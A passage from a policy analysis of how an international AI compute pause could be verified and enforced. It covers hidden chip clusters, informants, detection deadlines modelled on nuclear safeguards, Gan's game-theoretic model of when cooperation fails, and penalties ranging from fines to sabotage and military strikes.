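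Scher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as chips wear out and monitoring continues, but knows of no good estimate of the failure rate. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate mentioned earlier, about 96,000 of 100,000 hidden chips would remain after ten years. Heavy training may wear chips out faster. Teague and colleagues cite a run in which Meta's 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, which greatly overstates the failure rate, the losses would be about 17% a year and the stock would halve in a little under four years.

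If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, even a hidden cluster that lost 17% of its chips could do about five times as much after a year, provided it had access to the new methods. Wear therefore makes hidden chips less dangerous mainly under an agreement that also slows research, as the draft treaty tries to do.

The hidden stock will also shrink only if very few new chips enter it. Suppose the world makes 10 million chips a year and hidden chips fail at 5% a year. A hidden stock of 100,000 then loses 5,000 chips a year, which a violator can replace by diverting one new chip in 2,000. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that production can be controlled, because a covert factory could not make frontier chips today. Covert factories would be more feasible if simpler chips were eventually enough for a violation, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres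 they supplied.

### People who know about the cluster

A hidden cluster needs builders, suppliers and technicians, and any of them might reveal it. Meta's interruptions came about once every three hours, and at the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Teague and colleagues note that common repairs, such as unplugging and reseating a network connector, require someone on site. That person could report a violation without understanding the model or even knowing that a training run is under way, because under a treaty that requires owners to declare their chips, an undeclared cluster is already a violation.

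Spreading the chips over many small sites makes each site harder to detect, but it also means more people know about the operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network of tens of thousands of sites and argues that the organisers could never rule out a visiting technician reporting it.

If each of *n* people independently reports the cluster with probability *w* in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*. The rates below are invented.

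| People who know | Each has a 0.5% chance of reporting | Each has a 1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 500 | 92% | 99% |

If 100 people each have a 0.5% chance of reporting, informants alone would exceed the 25% detection rate needed in the earlier example when the loss from punishment is 30, but fall well short of the 67% needed when the loss is 5. Doubling each person's chance of reporting would raise the detection rate to 63%, just short of that 67%. The risk also accumulates over time, so 100 people keeping a secret for five years are as likely to produce an informant as 500 people keeping it for one.

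In practice, employees' decisions to report are not independent, because a government can lower all their chances of reporting together by selecting loyal staff, watching them and threatening their families. Inspectors also have to believe the report and reach the site before the owner moves the chips.

Rewards and protection for informants are meant to raise *w*. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections among its tools for verifying developers' claims. Scher recommends anonymous reporting channels, asylum that extends to an informant's family, and payments modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's. The Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

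The size of such a reward depends on the fine. If a company is fined $10 million, the informant gets $1 million to $3 million, which may not seem worth the danger. With a fine of $1 billion, the informant would get at least $100 million. Small fines can therefore encourage cheating both by reducing what the violator loses and by making it less likely that anyone reports the violation. A state might never pay a fine, so a treaty would probably need its own fund for rewards. Paying only for reports that inspectors confirm would discourage people from inventing hidden clusters.

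A report is most useful if inspectors can act on it. Suppose they can visit 100 buildings a year and one of 5,000 plausible buildings contains a hidden cluster. Random visits would find it 2% of the time, but a tip that narrowed the search to 200 buildings would raise this to 50%. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, and the host cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right, so a similar right in a compute treaty might not worry a violator much.

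### Watching the researchers

Inspectors can also interview the people a secret project would want to hire. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier AI, few enough for a verification body to interview the most important ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at a facility. To guard against abuse, officials from the researcher's own country could oversee the interviews. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and undercover investigators could pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepts.

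A violator would then have to worry about each person it approached, including those who turned it down. Making the research a crime would also reduce the number of people willing to listen. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though this depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

Small experiments would remain very hard to catch. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models using less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers who want to confirm that an idea works at scale need more chips, which makes them easier to find.

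Monitoring researchers carries risks that monitoring chips does not. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Some of the tools are also unreliable. US intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, for example, but scientists have not established that these work for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. But if tens of thousands of people were screened, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of them would put hundreds or thousands of researchers under suspicion.

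AI may also reduce the number of researchers a secret project needs. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. A project that once needed 100 researchers might then need only 20, which would lower the chance that someone reports it from 39% to 10%, according to the earlier table. The technicians who keep the chips running would be harder to replace with AI, so they may become the people most likely to report the project.

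## Detecting a violation in time to respond

The detection rates discussed so far mostly ignore timing. An informant who reports a secret training run a year after it ends counts the same as one who reports it in its first week, even though after a year the violator has a finished model that nobody can take away. This section starts with nuclear inspections because inspectors there have worked to deadlines for decades.

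### Deadlines in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must detect the loss. The IAEA sets the amount using the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in processing. The agency bases the deadline on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested the necessary plants and finished every non-nuclear part.

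| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Either material in fresh compounds | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

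The targets in the last column come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. The agency may relax them for a state that it believes has no undeclared material. The glossary's 2022 edition still ties inspection frequency to such targets, but the agency now also plans inspections state by state.

The targets roughly follow the conversion times, except for the most dangerous material. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have bomb components about three weeks before the inspectors returned. Some critics also think the quantities are too large. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argued for cutting the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. If 1 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb, a state could take enough for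 several bombs without reaching the amount inspectors are looking for.

The 2001 glossary also gives the detection probabilities the IAEA used to decide how many items to sample. These were 90% for "high" and 20% for "low", usually with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Neither detection probability comes from an estimate of what a state would gain by cheating. The agency expects better detection to increase deterrence, but the 2022 glossary calls it "essentially non-quantifiable".

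### What would count as a significant quantity of compute?

The amount of training compute that an agreement prohibits is the obvious candidate for a compute equivalent of the significant quantity used in nuclear safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets that amount at 10^24 FLOP. The significant quantity of plutonium is still 8 kg, as it was in 2001, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as algorithms improve.

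Koopmanschap and Barten therefore leave the threshold open and ask how small a facility can be before each enforcement method stops working. They call this size the method's breaking point and put it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents for satellites. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a cluster of that size performs 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^24 FLOP in three days. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find could therefore finish a forbidden run between two monthly inspections.

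The length of the training run is the equivalent of conversion time, and it depends on how many chips the violator has. Ten times as many chips would cut the 29 days to about three, if the violator could use them equally efficiently. Inspectors would therefore have to base their deadline on the largest cluster someone could misuse, and shorten it as clusters grew.

Verifiers would also have to watch for slow violations. Nuclear inspectors distinguish abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. Compute could be misused either way, by taking over a large cluster for a few days or by using many small ones for months. Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centres too small for a large training run, but warn that better methods of distributed training could let a developer combine several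 of them. Exemptions would then need to limit the total exempt compute as well as the amount at each site.

Late detection is worse for compute than for plutonium because models can be copied. Inspectors who discover that 8 kg of plutonium is missing may still be able to recover it, and in the meantime it is enough for only one bomb. A developer can copy a finished model to several countries in a day and run it on any suitable chips. Daley argues that finding a run only after the violator has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. By that standard, Shavit's snapshot scheme would often be too late, because its figures assume that inspectors catch a run within 30 days of its end. Daley wants chips that report on their work during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious runs. Even if inspectors catch a run halfway, the violator has a half-trained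 model that it could copy and finish training elsewhere, which is much more useful than half the plutonium needed for a bomb.

The owner of a finished model still has to use it, for example to design weapons or speed up research, before it can give them a decisive advantage, and rivals can respond in the meantime. A 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, divided the task into gathering information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically and taking countermeasures in time. The time to respond runs out when countermeasures would no longer work, which may be well after the training run ends.

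*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is cautiously optimistic about applying the nuclear experience to AI. For each of three kinds of nuclear treaty, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems had serious ones. But this optimism is mainly about AI development that needs a lot of compute, so it is less justified as the amount needed falls.

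### From a deadline to a detection rate

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) added a deadline to the inspection games described earlier. The inspector makes a fixed number of visits and must detect a violation within a "critical time" for the agreement to achieve its purpose.

Gan uses a simpler version, in which evidence of a violation turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is w months long, the chance of at least one finding before it closes is

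1 − e^(−m × w)

If inspectors take ten months on average to find a violation (m = 0.1), they have a 70% chance of finding it in time when the window is 12 months and a 45% chance when it is six.

The relevant m is the detection rate for the violation that is hardest to find because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, a regime's chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would find misuse at declared sites at a rate of 0.5 a month but a hidden cluster at a rate of only 0.02, a violator who could hide a cluster would face a 21% chance of detection in 12 months.

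### Gan's four payoffs

In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months while continuing safety research. The leader is six months ahead. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4, and they split control equally unless one breaks out. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
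|---|---|---|---|
| C: both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it breaks out and the other does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both countries race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the other breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether the other complies (3.2 instead of 2.5) or races (1.0 instead of 0.6), so both race and get 1.0.

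A violator that the other country discovers in time gets R instead of T. On average, a secret advance is therefore worth

e^(−m × w) × T + (1 − e^(−m × w)) × R

A country has no reason to cheat if this is no more than C. Subtracting R from both sides gives e^(−m × w) × (T − R) ≤ C − R, and taking logarithms gives the rate of detection that deterrence requires:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

With these payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032. At that minimum rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a violation, but they would have a 32% chance of finding it within the window, the same figure as in the one-shot deterrence condition. A country that tried to break out would succeed the other 68% of the time.

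The countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. Gan assumes that a detection rate of m costs each country 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The required rate stays within this limit if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

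### Why the window shrinks

When the pause starts, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. Progress from this source slows as there is less left to learn, so the follower has to cover the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

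Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but it has four times the research capacity.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Monitoring cost to each country |
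|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and after that neither country would choose to keep bearing it. This can happen without any visible event, since both countries may have complied throughout and the gap between their best models is the same as when they signed.

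A fixed detection deadline therefore becomes inadequate during a long pause. A promise to find any violation within a year seems reasonable at the start, when catching up takes 12 months. If the follower cheats in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have kept the promise, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

Slow decisions also reduce the time available to respond. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation fails after month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If it needs two months, cooperation fails after month 10.9. Two months is a short time for a government to check ambiguous evidence, consult its allies and reverse a major policy.

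One remedy is to limit compute growth. According to *Plan A*, a post about further work on the AI Futures Project's proposed pause, Tom Davidson criticised the plan for adding "dry tinder", meaning chips that cannot be used for dangerous research during the pause but could quickly be switched to it if the agreement collapsed. The post suggests a variant that limits compute more and algorithms less, which it describes as easier to enforce. In Gan's model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so a complete freeze would stop it from shrinking. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would fail after month 10.9.

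The leader can also lengthen the window by keeping its methods secret. Halving the rate at which these methods spread to the follower lengthens the initial window from 12 to 14.9 months, whereas halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to only 13.3 months.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A country with a close rival has less time to respond to a violation. Gan varies how much the follower relies on its own research while keeping the follower six months behind the leader. The more the follower relies on its own research, the less it slows down as it catches up, and the more it benefits from extra chips.

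| Share of follower's initial progress from the leader's methods | Window at the start (months) | Cooperation fails after month |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None, with compute equal to the leader's | 4.4 | Never possible |

Deterring the last of these followers takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the main example. A larger capability lead would help. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, an agreement could start only if a follower with equal compute was at least 11.6 months behind, or a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute was at least 4.9 months behind.

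If the two countries have equally capable models, a secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately, so there is no window by this definition. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at this cost of monitoring. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. An agreement is therefore hardest to reach and sustain between equal rivals that both expect a small lead to be decisive, though they probably also have the strongest reasons to want one.

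### Adding a penalty

The following calculation adds a sanction to Gan's model and is this reference's own extension, not Gan's. Suppose that a violator caught within the window also pays a penalty F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. It then gets R − F instead of R, and the condition for deterrence becomes

m ≥ ln[(T − R + F) / (C − R + F)] / w

The most that the countries will pay for monitoring does not change, because a country that complies never pays the penalty.

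| Penalty F | Detection chance needed | Critical window (months) | Cooperation fails after about month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5.40 | 26 |
| 1 | 22% | 4.44 | 31 |
| 2 | 17% | 3.28 | No failure before month 31.8 |

Gan's model covers the period up to month 31.8, after which the pause will end before a violator could catch up. A penalty of 1, two thirds of what each country gains from cooperating, therefore keeps the agreement going for almost that whole period.

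This supports the claim that weak penalties encourage cheating, with two qualifications. First, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lowers the required chance of detection by ten percentage points, but raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by only five more. Second, a penalty does not stop a breakout that someone attempts despite it. If the countries responded to a penalty of 1 by cutting monitoring to the new minimum, an attempted breakout would succeed 78% of the time instead of 68%. Countries that worry about miscalculation would do better to keep the monitoring and treat the penalty as a margin of safety.

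The same penalty is less effective between near-equal rivals. With F = 1, the critical window is almost exactly the 4.4 months that a follower with the leader's compute needs to catch up, so the agreement would be on the verge of failing from its first day. With F = 2, it would last about six months.

The calculation assumes that the other parties are certain to impose the penalty and that imposing it doesn't hurt them. If they would impose it only half the time, a penalty of 2 deters no better than a certain penalty of 1. If imposing it also hurt them, they might not do it at all. The calculation, like Gan, also leaves out false accusations, which would make a heavy penalty hurt honest countries too.

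### How much depends on the payoffs

The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, so the dates are useful for comparing different sets of assumptions but do not predict how long a real treaty would last.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation fails after month |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | No failure before 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
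| Leader expects 55% of control in a race, follower 45% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Both countries value control at 8 instead of 4 (own calculation) | About 11 |

The third row shows the effect of unequal prospects. A follower that expects to lose a race gains less from an agreement that preserves its inferior position, so it is more tempted to break out. In the fourth row, safety research makes cooperation less dangerous, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6.

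Ambition has a large effect. If both countries value control at 8, the payoffs become 4.3 for cooperation, 6.4 for a breakout and 2.2 for a race, and deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection. A penalty of 1 would lower the required chance to 40% and postpone the failure to about month 20.

The results also depend on how dangerous a race would be. In the main example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but Gan's own simulation of a race produces a figure of 80%. At 80%, the leader's threat to restart is not credible at first, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation then works only until month 10.4. In a safer version of the simulation, where a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, the countries have less to gain from avoiding a race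 and cooperation fails almost immediately.

All of this assumes that a follower gains something important by overtaking a leader that has paused. In Gan's main simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but then slows down because it has nobody ahead to learn from. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is therefore not decisive if only that milestone matters. But if a temporary lead is enough to disable a rival's weapons or data centres, 12 months may be too high an estimate of the time available.

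## Which penalties are proposed and whether they would be imposed

In Gan's model, a penalty prolongs an agreement only if potential violators expect someone to impose it. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much this expectation matters because they disagree about why states break treaties.

### Whether violators need punishing

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time, and that calculated violations are rare. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so governments can honestly disagree about what it requires. Some governments also lack the staff, the money or the control over their own companies to do what they promised. Punishment solves neither problem, and the Chayeses doubted that states would often impose sanctions, given the burden on the states imposing them. They recommended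 clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance looks easy because most treaties demand little. They call an agreement deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each party more to gain from cheating, so it needs a heavier penalty. The deterrence condition gives the same result. The loss L has to exceed the gain G if the chance of punishment is 50%, and three times G if the chance is 25%, so in either case doubling G doubles the penalty required.

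Some proposed compute limits are much stricter than others. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would have changed little in 2026, when Anthropic trained most of its new Claude models with less than 10^26. Perfect compliance with that cap would therefore be poor evidence that the same states would keep to a cap of 10^24. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, two openly available models from 2025 already exceed the stricter cap, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

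A deep limit on compute could shrink the leading state's lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and that restricting American compute would probably reduce that lead but not eliminate it. The follower gives up a chance to overtake. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* points out that China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. If China agreed to slow down now, it would accept a limit just as its advantages were becoming clearer.

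The Chayeses' view fits honest mistakes, which would probably cause many early disputes under a compute treaty. For example, the draft treaty has to specify whether FLOP are counted in a standard number format or in the format the developer used, because the two methods can give different totals for the same run. It uses the higher total. But better drafting would not stop a government that wants a breakout. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observes that some states have signed arms-control treaties intending to cheat, and that getting unwilling states to comply is a fundamentally different task from helping willing ones. A cap that makes states lose their lead is likely to make some of them less willing to comply.

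### Extra inspections and the loss of chips

Under the draft treaty, a party that suspects another party of a violation notifies that party and the treaty's Executive Council. The accused party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

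This is fast by diplomatic standards, but a large training run could finish sooner. If the accused party used all the time it is allowed, inspectors would arrive at least six days after the complaint, while 10,000 hidden H100s can pass 10^24 FLOP in three days. A party with credible information can request an inspection without waiting for an explanation, but the Council still has to approve it, and the host has up to 24 hours to open the site. During the 24 hours before the inspection, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but these searches would not stop anyone from sending the model out over a network.

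A more serious weakness is that the Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either country can block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it broke the agreement. The Council could punish a third country if both members agreed, but it could hardly ever punish the members themselves, which are the two states with the most compute. For them, the chance q that punishment follows detection is close to zero unless the other acts alone.

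Extra inspections are the least burdensome of these penalties. They take up inspectors' time, expose some of the violator's secrets and make the next violation easier to catch, so they are a sensible response to a discrepancy that has not been fully explained. However, they do not take back a model that has already been trained, and they would do little to deter a government hoping for a decisive lead.

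Forfeiting chips is a harsher penalty, because it leaves the violator with less hardware for another attempt. But the violator has to hand the chips over, and a state that has hidden one cluster may refuse to surrender another. To deal with withdrawal, the draft treaty's notes mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. The same arrangement could serve as collateral against cheating. It would work quickly and put little burden on the other parties, but it would give the host countries considerable leverage, and no major power is likely to send abroad the chips its military and intelligence agencies use.

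### Fines on AI developers

The draft treaty requires each party to penalise its own researchers and organisations heavily enough to deter them, and leaves the amounts to national law. It does not fine states. Two existing laws show what penalties legislators have been willing to impose on AI developers, though neither caps training compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

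The draft treaty puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, enough to buy 32 H100s at that price. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would cost more than $310 million, and an additional $1 million would not deter a developer prepared to spend that much on a secret training run.

The European fine is far larger for a big company. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. If a forbidden model would add €1 billion to the developer's profits, and the developer could keep selling it after paying the fine, it would gain €400 million even if a fine were certain. But the European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. If the developer lost the whole €1 billion as well as the fine, a 63% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. Restricting market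 access can therefore deter a developer more than the fine does, although the developer might still sell the model outside Europe or use it internally.

Turnover is also a poor measure of how much a developer could gain by breaking an agreement. Three per cent of turnover exceeds €15 million only for companies with sales above €500 million. A well-funded start-up with no sales would owe at most €15 million, yet it might gain more than an established company from a model that overtook everyone else's. The start-up would face no fine under New York's law, which applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A government that fined its own laboratory would be fining itself.

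Fines are also slow, since regulators have to investigate and companies can appeal. Prison sentences might do more to deter the managers who order a violation. The draft treaty notes that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made unauthorised disclosures punishable by imprisonment. Neither fines nor prison will deter a company whose own government ordered the training run.

### Trade restrictions and a return to racing

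Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. They propose the threat to bring China into an agreement, but Washington could also use it to keep China in one. A government can announce trade restrictions within days and tighten them in steps. It can also lift them if an accusation of cheating turns out to be wrong, whereas it cannot undo a missile strike.

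China has less to lose from a chip embargo than a country that receives the best American chips, because export controls already bar it from importing any better than the H200. An agreement that first relaxed those controls would give the United States more to take away, although chips already delivered would stay in China.

Trade penalties also hurt the country that imposes them. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Trump's trade war in 2025 provoked massive and effective Chinese retaliation, and he backed down. A government considering a violation might conclude that it could outlast any embargo. That could be wrong, because a secret attempt to gain a decisive lead would alarm the US government much more than a trade deficit does, but the violator would need to hold out only until it finished its model.

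A rival can also respond by restarting its own AI programme, which needs nobody's permission. But this takes months to have much effect, and it brings back the danger that the agreement was supposed to prevent. If the violator is the follower, a milder penalty might work. The leader could keep its newest models and methods to itself, which could slow the follower without speeding up the leader's own research. The leader would lose customers abroad, and it could not stop every leak. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if it could not follow closely behind American developers, though ChinaTalk does not present this as a penalty. A follower has no equivalent penalty to use against a leader that cheats.

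### Sabotage and military force

The draft treaty lets any party act alone, so a veto in the Council cannot block enforcement. On credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, a party may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The treaty treats any unauthorised development beyond its training limits as aimed at superintelligence, so a single run of more than 10^24 FLOP could be grounds for such actions. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action afterwards. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably veto a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

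Without this article, the draft has almost no way to punish its two most important members, the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Its precedents for using force include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. These are not very reassuring, because neither target was nuclear-armed. A nuclear-armed government might well break its promise not to treat an attack on its data centres as a provocation.

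Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that such threats already exist without a treaty. They also think a treaty without such threats would fail, because each side would fear the other's secret work. If a state bids for dominance through AI, they expect its rivals to disable the project, because the rivals are in danger whether the state succeeds or loses control of the system. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

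MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because the attack stops the violator from getting the model it wanted. Covert sabotage is less useful for discouraging a second attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise many cyberattacks. This protects the attacker from retaliation, but a government that blames its failed run on a software bug does not learn that its rivals will stop the next one.

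*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual sabotage would slow both sides down. It objects that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that protecting a project is impractical. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres.

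This is a good answer for the largest data centres, but not for a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which a government could put in an existing tunnel. Rivals would also have to find such a cluster before they could attack it. The threat of sabotage is therefore most convincing against projects that would be hard to hide.

Researchers also disagree about whether states would carry out such attacks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme, as expecting preventive conflict, and a 2025 study by Burdette and colleagues at the other. MAIM deters very little if attacks are unlikely, but if they are likely it also endangers innocent projects, because a rival needs only to believe that a project is an unacceptable risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services, so their proposal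 needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty.

The table compares the penalties from mild to severe. The speeds and costs are rough judgements.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | How quickly it works | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | Treaty council | Days to weeks | Inspectors' time |
| Fines on companies | National regulators and courts | Months to years | Low, unless the company is important to the economy |
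| Loss of chips | Treaty council, or a country that hosts the chips | Days if a host country has them, otherwise uncertain | Low |
| Trade restrictions | Individual governments | Days to announce, months to hurt | Lost trade and retaliation |
| Return to racing | Any rival with enough chips | Months | The danger the agreement was meant to prevent |
| Sabotage | Any state with the skills and access | Hours to months | Sabotage in return |
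| Military strikes | A few powerful states | Hours | Possibly war |

### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that the arms control debate focused too much on catching violators and too little on what would happen to them. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if the state fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961).

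Roberts summarises Iklé's doubts about each of these consequences. The world soon forgets a violation, and sanctions would restrain a cautious government better than an adventurous one. If the injured country merely restores the previous situation, the violator gains when nobody notices and ends up no worse off than before the treaty when somebody does.

Restarting a paused AI programme is a restorative measure, and Gan's payoffs show when Iklé's objection applies to it. A violator whose rival catches it in time ends up worse off, not "even", because it has exchanged an agreement worth 2.5 for a race worth 1.0. The objection does apply to a state that values the agreement no more than the race, perhaps because it signed only to slow its rival down. That state would lose nothing if caught, so any chance of escaping detection would make cheating worthwhile.

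Deterring such a state takes punishment that goes beyond restoration, and Iklé thought that to impose it, the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a fiercer arms race. He expected governments to hesitate, because punishing a violation that has already succeeded can endanger other policies that seem more promising.

GZERO Media reports that the Trump administration similarly resisted tougher chip export rules because it wanted to sustain the AI boom and improve relations with Beijing, until a scandal at Nvidia made its position untenable. Even then, it designed November's rule on rented compute to avoid antagonising China too much, because Trump was about to meet Xi and a harsher rule might have spoiled the meeting.

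Doubtful evidence gives a reluctant government a reason to wait. Iklé wrote that the proof of a violation must seem authoritative and impartial to the public. By 2001, according to Roberts, many of America's allies considered the United States unreliable at finding and sharing such proof. One reason was that Washington had apparently failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical factory it bombed in Sudan had been involved in making weapons. Roberts adds that the allies found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in the punishment.

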